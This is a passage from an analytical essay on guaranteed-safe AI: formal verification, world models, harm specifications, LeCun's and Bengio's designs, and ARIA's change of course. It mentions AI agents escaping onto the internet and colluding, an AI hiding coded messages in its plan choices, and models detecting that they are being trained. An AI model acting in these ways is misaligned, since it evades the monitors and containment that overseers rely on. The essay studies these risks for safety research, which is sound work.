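Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that these guarantees are about a model of the world, not the world itself. His example is the Mars rover Perseverance, whose engineers used formal verification to check that its onboard software would run without certain bugs. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which a program could prove such things, and nobody can measure the starting conditions in enough detail.

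Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replies that a model can be true without being exact (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*). The heater's model doesn't need to include every draught. She gives the example of Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to simulate, but adding three imaginary springs made the simulation accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. Nobody had proved how far the springs could differ from real rubber, so the simulation doesn't provide a guarantee, but a monitor could watch for differences during play.

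Her reply works for the heater because engineers can measure how quickly a room warms up, but it is much less clear whether it works for biology. Dickson notes that one of the most advanced cell simulations, from 2022, covered 20 minutes of a single very simple cell's life. He thinks researchers would need to simulate a whole body for years to predict what a new virus would do to a person.

Ammann replies that no such prediction is necessary. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and show that no pair lets the virus in. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, just as the heater's verifier rejects +2.3. She admits that the full scheme is too hard for current technology. It also requires a complete list of the ways a sequence can do harm. Dickson mentions that someone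 could also use a gene-editing tool to insert the sequence directly into a cell's DNA. A model that leaves this out is unsound, however strict its protein checks are.

In a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, says that proving DNA is safe for people would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but he thinks its supporters claim too much. His general objection is that a world model and a specification only shift the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather see that effort go directly into working out what could go wrong.

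Ammann answers that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a written model at least lets other people inspect them. That is a real advantage, but its value depends on how hard the assumptions are to check. For the heater, the question "will this network ever overheat the room?" becomes "can the room warm by more than 1 degree a minute by itself?", which an engineer can answer with a thermometer. For an AI that advises millions of people, the question becomes how all of them will react, which is no easier to answer than the original one.

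Dalrymple and colleagues offer another argument for optimism. They say that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if the world is predictable enough for that, people can build good enough models of it. This conclusion seems hasty, because a guarantee has to cover every plan the system might propose, while an attacker needs only one that works. The AI's own model of the world might also be accurate but impossible for people to read.

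*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes a way to avoid writing every model by hand. An agent would learn a model from experience and build a simpler symbolic version that a program can analyse, with a measured limit on the error between the two. That limit would serve the same purpose as the heater's 1 degree. The paper cites work on separate parts of the system, but the combined system is still mostly a research goal.

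### Writing down "harm"

Unlike the heater's limit, which is a temperature, "never harm anyone" has no number attached. Dalrymple and colleagues make a first attempt to define harm. They give every outcome a value between 0 and 1, and each situation a default value, which is what a person could normally expect. They count an action as harmful if it leads to an outcome below the default and a different action would have led to a better one.

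Suppose the lender in the lending example refuses Ana, who meets all its rules. Her outcome is worth 0.5 without the loan and would have been worth 0.8 with it. The refusal does no harm if the default is set at 0.5, on the grounds that nobody is entitled to a loan, but it does harm if the default is set at 0.8, on the grounds that applicants who meet the rules normally get one. The definition is precise, but somebody has to choose the default, and most of the moral question lies in that choice. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition only a starting point.

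Harm depends on things outside the system, so proving that a program will never cause any would require a description of everything the program might affect, including undiscovered faults in other people's software.

Ammann's main reply is that designers don't need a general definition. They can list the states that a particular system must avoid, such as an overloaded power line, and specify the system's performance separately. AI tools can help by looking for surprising cases that the list permits. She accepts that this limits where the method applies. It suits power grids, supply chains and some research processes, but not problems that depend on what one individual decides to do, or chatbots, because language is too open-ended.

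The concession matters for AGI because most human work involves a lot of talking to people and acting on their requests. Ammann suggests covering a wide range of tasks with many narrow systems, each with its own model and limits. That could be very useful, but each new field would need its own modelling work, and a system that moves freely between fields might not fit any one model.

### How long a guarantee lasts

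Dickson also expects that any guarantees about the physical world will cover only short periods. This is a problem because the risk adds up. If the heater's risk is limited to 0.001 a minute, then by the formula (1 − ε)^n, its risk over 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, could be as high as 63%. To keep the risk below 1% for a year, the engineers would need to show that the risk in each minute was no more than about 1 in 50 million.

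Ammann thinks short guarantees can be enough if the system keeps renewing them. An operator could approve an AI system for a limited time and switch to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. The black-box simplex architecture does this continuously. A capable but unverified controller runs the system while a checker looks about two steps ahead. If the next steps might lead to a state from which a simpler backup controller couldn't recover, the backup takes over first. The checker therefore has to keep proving only that the backup could still recover, not that the capable controller is safe in the long run.

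A backup controller works well for a heater or an aircraft, as long as there is a safe state to return to. It can turn on a fan to cool an overheated room, but it can't undo the leak of a password or the release of a virus, so the verifier has to judge those actions correctly before they happen.

Ammann also discusses whether a clever AI could hide something in a plan that passes the check. At 47 degrees, the drying-room network can choose any input up to +2 and could use the exact choice to send a coded message to anyone who can read the thermometer. She proposes requiring proof that the plan is the only one that meets the specification. The AI can then only give that plan or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. Where this is too strict, designers could limit how many acceptable plans the AI may choose between.

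### A theorem about safe, trusted and general systems

Some limits on proof come from logic, not from a shortage of data. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI all at once. They use these words in strict senses:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
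- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every individual problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

The proof adapts a famous argument by the logician Kurt Gödel. Suppose a system called A examines programs and says whether they always finish. Someone writes a program called G that asks A about G itself. If A answers that G always finishes, G runs forever. Otherwise G stops at once. The argument then goes as follows:

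1. If A said that G always finishes, G would run forever and A's claim would be false.
2. A is safe, so it never says this.
3. G therefore stops at once, which means that it does always finish.

Anyone who trusts A can follow these steps and prove that G finishes. A can't give that answer without making it false, so A fails on a problem that people can solve. This version assumes that A always replies and gives the same answer each time, but the full proof needs neither assumption. Upgrading A doesn't help, because someone can write a new G about the upgraded system.

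Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for finding routes through a network of points. They also relax the definition of safety so that A may give probabilities, as long as these are within 0.25 of the true values. Even then, if A always finishes, it always declines to answer for some program that provably stops with a probability of at least 0.99.

The theorem is sound, but its definitions limit what it means for AI safety. "Safe" here refers to false claims, not harm, so the theorem doesn't rule out a controller that keeps a room below 50 degrees. Its definition of AGI is also extremely demanding, because a single failure disqualifies a system. Panigrahy and Sharan say readers may prefer to call it superintelligence. A system that could do most tasks people can do, but answered "don't know" about programs like G, would still be an AGI in the ordinary sense. Panigrahy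 and Sharan acknowledge that such a system could solve a vast number of interesting problems, and that looser definitions might allow all three properties at once.

The result doesn't favour symbolic systems over neural networks either, since the proof makes no assumption about how A works. Its most relevant lesson for guaranteed safe AI is that a verifier which never approves anything unsafe will sometimes reject things people can see are safe. The designers of cautious models have already accepted this limitation.

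Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* also argues that specifying correct behaviour has limits in principle. It claims that even simplified ways for a system to verify the meaning of its own outputs are NP-complete. As with checking a network's weights, NP-completeness concerns only the worst case, so it doesn't rule out a method that works on systems designed to be easy to check.

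### What people and AI have verified so far

The largest successes are in ordinary software. Engineers have proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a programme called HACMS to build military systems that resist hackers. Ammann credits the programme with showing that formal methods can eliminate all exploitable bugs.

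A proof covers only the attacks its specification describes, and it assumes that the hardware works properly. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by interfering with the hardware. Verifying seL4 was also very slow. Tegmark and Omohundro call the effort "gargantuan", even though people could write down how the software should behave.

AI is making the proofs cheaper. Ammann reports that success rates on miniF2F, a standard set of formal mathematics problems, rose from 26% to 63% in a single year. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs, but doubts that it will help soon enough with models and specifications, where he thinks most of the difficulty lies. Ammann expects assistants that suggest parts of a model and look for gaps in it, while people keep the final say. (ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple worked when the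 2024 paper came out, has since changed course.)

In *Containment Verification* (May 2026), which bears on this disagreement, Moon and Varshney verified PocketFlow, a small framework that passes an AI agent's requests on to the outside world. A team of language-model agents wrote the specification, a model of the framework and the proof in Dafny, the language that Tegmark and Liu used for addition. Dafny includes a program that checks proofs automatically. The agent that derived the safety properties worked behind an information barrier, so that it couldn't simply describe what the code already did and call that safe. Further checks rejected specifications that were empty or didn't distinguish good behaviour from bad.

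The proof assumes that the AI might request any action the framework has a name for, in any order, and shows that the framework never passes on one that breaks the policy. The guarantee therefore holds however capable or badly trained the AI is. Moon and Varshney believe this is the first such proof for an agent framework.

This is good evidence that AI can write both specifications and proofs, at least for software. It is much weaker evidence about models of the physical world, and PocketFlow is deliberately minimal. The guarantee also holds only if every effect the agent can have passes through the framework, and it doesn't cover faults in Python, the operating system or the hardware. Moon and Varshney mention a recently disclosed flaw in the Linux operating system that had gone unnoticed for almost ten years. The OpenAI agents that got onto the internet in July 2026 crossed the kind of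 boundary such a proof is meant to protect, but a verified framework would have stopped them only if they had no way around it.

People also have to get the policy right. Suppose a company forbids its agent to make any payment above $100. A proof could show that no larger payment will go through, whatever the agent requests. But the agent could still make a thousand payments of $99 unless the policy also limited the total.

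## Which other designs keep goals separate from knowledge?

A payment limit restricts an agent from the outside but doesn't change the aims it learned in training. Some researchers would rather design the whole system so that its knowledge is separate from its goal. One part predicts what each action would lead to, another scores the predictions, and a third picks the action with the best score. Mickey's broom had this design and still flooded the workshop, but Mickey could have found and corrected the utility function in its program without having to teach the broom about buckets again.

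### Picking the cheapest plan

Suppose a warehouse robot has to deliver a parcel. Its world model predicts the next state of the warehouse from the current state and the robot's next action, and repeats this to the end of the plan. The planner adds up the costs of the predicted states and picks the actions with the lowest total:

total cost = C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T), where sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ)

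Here s is a state, a is an action, Pred is the world model and C is the cost. If each state lasts one second, the owner might give it a cost of 1 for the time, plus w if the robot is within 2 metres of a person.

| Route | Seconds | Seconds near people | Cost if w = 0 | Cost if w = 5 | Cost if w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the packing area | 20 | 6 | 20 | 50 | 140 |
| Along its edge | 30 | 2 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
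| Around the outside | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The robot goes through the packing area if w is 0, along the edge if w is 5, and around the outside if w is 20. The owner can change the robot's behaviour by editing one number, whereas the CoinRun agent needed new levels and more training.

Other terms can still outweigh a penalty like w. If a blocked corridor lengthens the outside route to 90 seconds, a robot with w = 20 takes the edge route, which has a lower total of 70. The owner could instead make the 2 metres a constraint, so that the planner considers only plans in which no predicted state breaks it. The robot then takes the 90-second route, or stays where it is if no plan qualifies.

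### LeCun's objective-driven AI

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes a general version of this robot. A perception module turns sensor readings into a list of numbers that describes the current state. The system then searches for a plan that scores well on its objective, carries out the first action or two, observes the result and plans again. Control engineers have planned with models this way since the 1950s, but LeCun's system would learn its model, largely by observation.

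The cost has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost. Engineers write its terms, and training can't change them. The terms might cover overheating, damage and a low battery, and LeCun suggests adding social drives, such as finding people's pain unpleasant. TC, the trainable critic, learns from stored experience to predict later intrinsic costs, so the planner doesn't have to simulate as far ahead. It might learn that a half-empty battery at the far end of the warehouse usually leads to an empty one.

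In his later slides, LeCun (2023) divides the objectives into a task objective and immutable "guardrail" terms, which apply to every state along the predicted path. LeCun (2024) wants systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". But the planner in the 2023 slides minimises the guardrail terms together with the task objective, so they are penalties, like w, and prevent violations only if engineers make them steep enough.

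The 2022 design also has features that could weaken the fixed terms. A module called the configurator sets the weight of every term to suit the task, and a fixed term with a weight near zero has hardly any effect. Planning is slow, so the system trains a faster policy to copy the planner's choices. This policy acts without using the cost or the world model. If the owner raises w from 5 to 20, a robot that relies on the copy will keep taking the edge route until someone retrains it, because its goal is once again stored in its learned weights.

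### A readable cost and an unreadable state

A reward shapes a network only during training, whereas a planner uses its cost every time it makes a plan. This makes the cost more explicit, since people can read the formula, change it and look up why the planner rejected a route. But the formula takes its input from the perception module, whose outputs depend on training. A term for overheating can use a thermometer, but a term for being near a person needs a network that recognises people, and a term for people's pain would be much harder to build. If every worker in the training data wore a yellow jacket, the network meant to recognise people may have learned to recognise yellow jackets instead.

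The critique *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* also places the main difficulty in the intrinsic cost module. It accepts that LeCun's design might lead to controllable and kind AI, but only if someone solves a hard technical problem in that module.

Searching through more plans can make a model's errors more harmful. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in the survey *Towards Safe World Models* that a planner can favour actions whose outcomes its model predicts too optimistically. Suppose the warehouse model misses the people on 1% of routes. If the planner compares 500 slightly different routes through the packing area, about five will wrongly look empty. The planner will score those routes at 20 and the safe route at 50, and because it picks the lowest score, the robot will take one of the unsafe routes. A hard constraint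 wouldn't help, because the planner checks it against the same predictions.

LeCun's paper also allows the gradient of the cost to train the perception module and the world model, as well as guide planning. This training might teach the robot to avoid people, but it could also teach it not to notice them, since that would lower the predicted cost just as well.

Planning with learned models works in narrower settings. Wang and colleagues cite MuZero, which searches through futures that its own model predicts, and DayDreamer, which applied the approach to physical robots. Neither was a test of whether fixed cost terms would keep a general system safe.

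### What LeCun's companies are building

After LeCun announced that he was leaving Meta, Fortune (2025) reported that his new company, AMI Labs, was raising money at a valuation of about $3.5 billion. AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* describes a plan to develop world models that learn abstract representations of sensor data and ignore unpredictable details. A system would use these models to plan actions "subject to safety guardrails". The plan is close to the 2022 design and does not mention a role for symbols or logic.

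Ignoring unpredictable details makes prediction easier, but it could hide a danger. Wang and colleagues warn that a state can contain everything a system needs for its task and still lack something it needs to act safely. For example, the most important fact for a robot driving behind a worker may be whether the worker is about to step backwards, which is hard to predict.

LeCun also chairs the technical research board of a separate company, Logical Intelligence. Its model Kona is an energy-based model, which gives a whole chain of reasoning a score, called its energy. The score is lower when the chain fits the problem's constraints better, so Kona adjusts the chain to lower it. According to Logical Intelligence's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026), Kona learns this score from training and reasons in continuous vectors instead of words, a description that fits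 a neural network. A second system, Aleph, coordinates Kona, language models and other tools, and can produce machine-checkable proofs.

In *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams*, Marcus says that LeCun has joined "what sounds like a neurosymbolic AI company", apparently Logical Intelligence, and calls this a complete reversal. His description of the company is reasonable, since Aleph is a hybrid in the same sense as AlphaProof. It is less clear that LeCun has reversed his position, because he says in the company's announcement that he has always thought reasoning "should be formulated as an optimization problem", and he proposed the same thing in 2022.

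A learned score can be wrong about whether a plan breaks a rule, so any certainty has to come from the proof checker. Logical Intelligence advertises "Certainty, Not Probability" on its *Kona 1.0* product page, but in its technical explanation it says only that the score must give guidance "even if imperfectly". The evidence for Kona is also thin. The company launched it with a public demonstration on sudoku, which the Tiny Recursive Model, an ordinary neural network, can also solve. Aleph's near-perfect result on PutnamBench, a set of hard formal mathematics problems, is more impressive, although the company reported it itself.

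### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, favors a design with a predictor but no planner. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a Scientist AI that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals. One part would generate theories that fit the data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories. People could use it for research, including research on safer AI, or as a guardrail that checks what other AI systems propose to do.

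Keeping several theories in play matters most for the guardrail. Suppose an AI agent at a chemical plant wants to open a valve. The plant's records support two theories:

- The tank behind the valve is empty. This is 90% likely, and opening the valve would then carry a 0.1% risk of a leak.
- The tank is still under pressure. This is 10% likely, and the risk would then be 20%.

The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. If the plant's limit is 1%, the guardrail blocks the action. A system that kept only the more likely theory would report a risk of 0.1% and allow the action. An earlier paper, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues' *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), aims to find a context-dependent upper bound on the probability that an action breaks a safety specification.

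Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is developing the design. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains two rules meant to stop the predictor from picking up goals during training:

- **Contextualisation.** Measurements and proven results enter the training data as facts, while most other text enters as a record of who said what. The words "ignore all previous instructions" then count only as something that someone wrote, so they should have little force as a command.
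- **Consequence invariance.** Training never rewards a prediction for what happens after people hear it. A footballer who predicts that his team will lose can make himself right by playing badly. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, so training gives it no reason to do anything similar.

Consequence invariance would also rule out training perception to lower the cost of actions, the step that might teach LeCun's robot to overlook people.

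Before the system releases an answer, ordinary code uses the predictor to estimate the probability of harm with the answer and without it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the code withholds it. If the risk without the answer were 1%, releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by about 42.

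The designers therefore state what they want as a list of harms and a threshold, which anyone can read. But they write the harms in ordinary language, which the predictor, a neural network, has to interpret. Dalrymple and colleagues put specifications of this kind near the bottom of their scale.

### The safety argument of 2026

The 2025 paper also claims that a Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computing power brings the system closer to it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a formal argument. To cause a disaster despite its guardrail, the predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many answers. Very few possible predictors would do that, and training that ignores consequences does not favor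 them. The paper proves, under stated assumptions, that training has only a small probability of producing a dangerous predictor.

The argument is appealing if errors are independent, but it could fail if they share a cause. If a disaster needs 20 wrong answers and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of all 20 is 10⁻⁴⁰. But if all the errors come from one mistaken belief about a chemical, the chance could be as high as 1%. The 2026 proof covers the whole space of possible predictors instead of multiplying chances, and it leaves out honest, uncoordinated mistakes. One false belief could still produce errors that look coordinated without any hidden goal.

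Emergent misalignment gives some reason to worry, because training on a few thousand examples of bad code changed models' answers on unrelated subjects. Bengio and colleagues can reply that those models had learned to imitate authors, which contextualisation should prevent. This is plausible, but their paper gives only the requirements for contextualisation, not a finished method. Another neural network would presumably have to sort trillions of words into facts and claims, and it would make its own mistakes.

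The guarantee also covers only what the predictor could reasonably conclude from its data. An honest predictor will miss a hazard if the data contain no sign of it. According to the summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. Honesty alone is not enough for a guardrail, because a missing warning can do as much damage as a false one.

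LawZero's published case consists mainly of theory, along with proposed experiments. LawZero has also tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters by disturbing their activations at one sentence and asking them which sentence it was. The models could often identify it perfectly. Some training methods disturb a network in a similar way, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained. This finding is useful for understanding the risk, but the experiments didn't test the Scientist AI itself.

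### Turning a predictor into an agent

The obvious objection to a predictor without goals is that someone can add one. A short program could list possible actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each is to bring about some outcome, and carry out the one most likely to succeed. This is the same design as the warehouse planner, with the Scientist AI as its world model. In a discussion published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, LeCun recommends much the same step for science, using optimisation with a predictive model to find the interventions that produce a desired result.

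Adding a goal brings back the problem of stating it correctly. If the goal were Mickey's utility function, even an honest predictor wouldn't prevent the flood unless someone had included floods in the guardrail's list of harms. Anyone who stole the weights could also leave out the guardrail.

Bengio and colleagues accept that agents are possible and would put any agency in code that people can audit. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in 2026, reports that Bengio has extended the design and believes it can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The July 2026 argument doesn't establish that it can. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the argument doesn't by itself cover deliberate misuse or larger agentic systems, and describes agents as a subject of current research.

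A predictor can also influence events without an added planner. Suppose a bank will fail if a trusted AI predicts its failure and survive if the AI predicts survival. Both predictions would come true, so accuracy alone can't decide between them. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* recommends a predictor that ignores the effects of its own answer. The 2025 Scientist AI paper similarly suggests asking what would happen in a world where the AI didn't exist or had no influence. This removes the choice between self-fulfilling predictions, but the answer may be wrong in the real world, where depositors have read it.

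### Limited services and human-like steps

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether anyone needs a single general agent. In his model, called comprehensive AI services, many systems together provide general ability. Each does a limited job, such as translating text or developing new services. A translation system may know a great deal about the world, and its network may be unreadable, but developers would control it by limiting its task, information and resources.

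Drexler describes a way AI could develop rather than a particular machine, so no single system can prove him right or wrong. Developers have partly departed from this path by using the same language model to translate, write code and act as an agent. Drexler also argues that people can readily prevent advanced systems from colluding. The Hugging Face incident is only weak evidence against this, because OpenAI had let its agents work together in training. He says that services would ease the problem of controlling AGI but not solve it.

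In 2023, Conjecture, a London AI company, proposed cognitive emulation, which means building systems that reason in steps like a person's, so that people can follow the work and know the system's limits. A lender's system might read a payslip, calculate the applicant's debt ratio and apply the limit as three separate steps, and a loan officer could check each result. Neural networks could do some of the steps, but the design would keep as little of the work as possible hidden inside them.

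Cognitive emulation would make many errors easier to locate, but it would work less well for skills that people can't break into steps, such as recognising a face. It appears to have remained a research programme, with no public demonstration of general ability.

### The designs compared

| Design | Neural parts | Where people state the goal | What people can check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
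| Objective-driven AI | Perception, world model, critic and fast policy | Fixed cost terms and their weights | The cost formula and each plan's predicted cost | Learned planners work in games and robotics, but these don't test the safety claim |
| Kona with Aleph | Kona's score and the language models | The problem's constraints or the theorem to prove | Formal proofs | The company's own sudoku and mathematics results |
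| Scientist AI | The predictor | A list of harms and a risk threshold | The surrounding code, and predictions against later events | A proof under stated assumptions, with experiments proposed |
| Comprehensive AI services | Many of the services | Each service's task | Each service's output and access to resources | A model of how AI might develop |
| Cognitive emulation | Some individual steps | The overall procedure | The result of each step | A proposal |

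All five designs rely on neural networks for much of their knowledge. Developers could test how well a system separates that knowledge from its goal by changing the stated goal but not the weights, then checking whether the behaviour changes to match. The warehouse robot would pass this test when planning but fail it when using its fast policy.

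## Could a more specifiable design keep up with neural networks?

A safer design protects people only if someone uses it in place of a more dangerous one. OpenAI's sparse networks are easier to read than ordinary ones but need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, so a company that switched to them would probably lose its customers to a rival. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, says that a system's safety doesn't matter unless it is "an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives". A law or an agreement between developers could remove those alternatives, but few governments or companies would accept one that made them give up nearly all the benefits of AI.

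### Working on the AI that people will probably build

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that safety researchers should concentrate on "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He claimed only that the chance of this was above 10%, but he thought it deserved priority, partly because researchers could start at once with existing techniques and any other kind of AGI would probably use many of the same ones. If AGI came soon, there would also be less time to invent another approach, and safety work would be more urgent.

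Waiting to see which technique wins would save less effort than it seems. If the most likely candidate has a 25% chance of winning, work done once the winner is known would be at most four times as productive as work on that candidate now.

Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought prosaic AGI probably couldn't be made safe. Christiano replied that it is very hard to be confident of this, because the claim covers every method anyone might ever think of. He also thought strong evidence for it would be extremely useful, since AI researchers probably wouldn't seriously shift to another approach without such evidence. On this view, even people who want a different design have a reason to study neural networks.

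Supporters of other designs can reply that this reasoning is self-fulfilling. If researchers and investors all back the technology that seems most likely to succeed, the alternatives stay weak, which then seems to justify not backing them. Dalrymple saw something like this in 2024, when very little research went into quantitative safety guarantees because people commonly thought them impossible or impractical. Inductive logic programming also has few researchers, so its poor results on most tasks may partly reflect neglect.

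I think history partly supports this reply. Symbolic AI was the favourite for decades before neural networks overtook it, so a field can misjudge which approach to fund. Neglect is a good explanation when nobody has tried a method at scale, but it is a weaker one for Cyc, which kept growing without getting noticeably more capable.

### How far behind is too far?

Dalrymple tried to break this circle at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. He planned to build a gatekeeper, an AI that would work out the consequences of another AI's proposed actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. Some frontier models (the most capable available) would help experts write the world model and the safety specification, and others would search for proofs. A training process would turn another into an easily verified network, which would do the actual job, such as balancing an electricity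 grid.

The plan never involved replacing neural networks. People would design the language for the world model, and AI would help fill in the model's contents. Dalrymple quoted *The Bitter Lesson* to explain why people shouldn't write those contents by hand.

He hoped that a successful demonstration would change how developers saw their choices, which he modelled as a game. Each of two players either races ahead with mainstream AI or commits to using powerful AI only inside systems with safety guarantees. An accident is worth 0 to everyone, and winning the race without an accident is worth 1. A safe design yields only a fraction α₀ of the economic value for T years, until the most dangerous period is over, and the full value after that. Dalrymple discounts future value by 5.33% a year, so the share that a safe design keeps overall is

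α = α₀ × (1 − γ^T) + γ^T, where γ = 1 / 1.0533

In his hopeful case, T is 10 years and α₀ is 16.9%, which makes α about 66%.

To simplify, suppose mainstream AI has a 50% chance of causing an accident and safe designs have none. Suppose also that a player who races always beats one who doesn't, and that if mainstream AI wins without an accident, the loser keeps 20% of the value. If the full value is 1, a player who races against a cautious rival has an expected payoff of 0.50, and the rival has 0.10. If both race, each has an expected payoff of 0.30.

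| Years of restriction | Value available meanwhile | Payoff if both choose safe designs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.9% | 0.66 | Each does best to be cautious if the other is |
| 20 | 5% | 0.39 | Both would gain from an agreement, but each could gain more by breaking it |
| 30 | 3% | 0.23 | Both would rather race |

Dalrymple thought cooperation would become a rational choice if the restricted period was under 15 years and safe designs delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. A safer design could therefore be far less useful than neural networks for a decade and still be worth choosing, provided each player trusted the other to choose it too. Without that trust, racing is better even in the top row, because 0.30 is more than 0.10.

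The case for waiting depends heavily on the high chance of an accident, so it is much weaker for players who think mainstream AI is fairly safe.

### ARIA changes course

ARIA planned to pay for the machine learning with a single £18 million grant. It had already funded a handful of teams to develop proposals when it published its call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), which offered the grant to a non-profit organisation in Britain. For-profit companies couldn't run the project themselves, and applicants had to find at least £3.6 million elsewhere. Applications closed on October 1, 2025, and the work would last from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

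ARIA never awarded the grant. On November 28 it published an interview with Dalrymple, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), in which he said he would probably have chosen nobody. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought ordinary models would soon have many of the abilities the new organisation was supposed to develop. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer suggested stopping immediately.

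The £18 million went to the programme's verification tools instead. Dalrymple had wanted these mainly for controlling physical systems such as power grids, but he broadened them to cover software, hardware and groups of AI agents. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power and water systems. He also pointed out that frontier companies could train their models on such tasks. A proof must cover every case, so it is much harder for a model to cheat on than a set of tests.

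In 2026, Ammann became the programme's director and Dalrymple its technical adviser. ARIA also dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. It had hoped to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a gatekeeper, with much less risk than an ordinary chat service. But ARIA says on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that AI progress has disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper does little to stop people who can already get similar AI without one.

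In the revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026, Ammann also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, which requires much less cooperation because a verified firewall protects a water company whether or not anyone else adopts one.

### What stayed in writing

Ammann wants large groups of AI agents to write world models, specifications and proofs in a shared database. The database would accept a theorem only if a proof checker verified it. For systems too complicated for an ordinary proof, a neural network could search for a certificate, a compact mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check.

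Suppose the target temperature in the room for drying timber is 40 degrees, and a program can show that, without outside disturbances, the distance from the target shrinks by at least 10% every minute. A room that starts 5 degrees away will be at most 4.5 degrees away after one minute and about 1.7 after ten. It can therefore never drift above 45, and we know this without examining each minute separately. A quantity that always falls in this way is called a Lyapunov function. Finding one by hand for a power grid may be hopeless, but a neural network can search for one and a small, trusted program can check it.

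People still have to get the specifications right. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions behind them, so the programme is spending part of its money on tools that help people find hidden assumptions and surprising cases. People don't have to trust the AI agents blindly, but how much the agents can help depends on how reliable they are. The programme is still considering whether to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

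ARIA thus kept the written specifications and relied on frontier networks for the reasoning. This is useful evidence about competition, since even people committed to mathematical guarantees decided that a specialised machine-learning effort wasn't worth £18 million. ARIA cancelled the work before it began, based on a forecast rather than a failed experiment. The decision also doesn't test symbolic AI, which the programme never tried to use as a replacement for neural networks.

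### Dalrymple on how hard alignment is

Dalrymple has also changed his mind about neural networks themselves. He explains why in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, an online dialogue from before the July 2026 incidents between him, under the name davidad, and an interviewer called Vals. He now thinks AI development is probably "in the right basin". He means that current models, even if flawed, will probably converge on good values if they keep improving themselves, as a ball released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom.

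His main reason is that language models read a vast amount of human writing before anyone trains them to pursue goals. He thinks this gives them a fairly good idea of what it means to be good or wise, which later training can build on. He contrasts them with AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned to win from scratch and never had that idea. He puts the remaining risk at 5 to 8%, which he still considers unacceptable, and he sees formal verification as a way to remove leftover errors and deceptions.

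Vals objects that many people report that the best models regularly lie or make mistakes, and that a basin can have hidden ways out. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* grants that parts of alignment are proving easier than people feared, but argues that the hardest part remains untouched because current models aren't really superhuman. I find these objections fairly strong because knowing what goodness is doesn't guarantee acting on it, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

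Dalrymple's new estimate also weakens his old case for cooperation, though he doesn't make this calculation. If mainstream AI has an 8% chance of causing an accident instead of 50%, racing against a cautious rival is worth 0.92. Mutual caution is still worth 0.66 in the hopeful case, and mutual racing is worth about 0.55. Both players would gain from agreeing to be cautious, but each could now gain more by breaking the agreement while the other kept it.

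### Do the 2026 pauses give other designs time?

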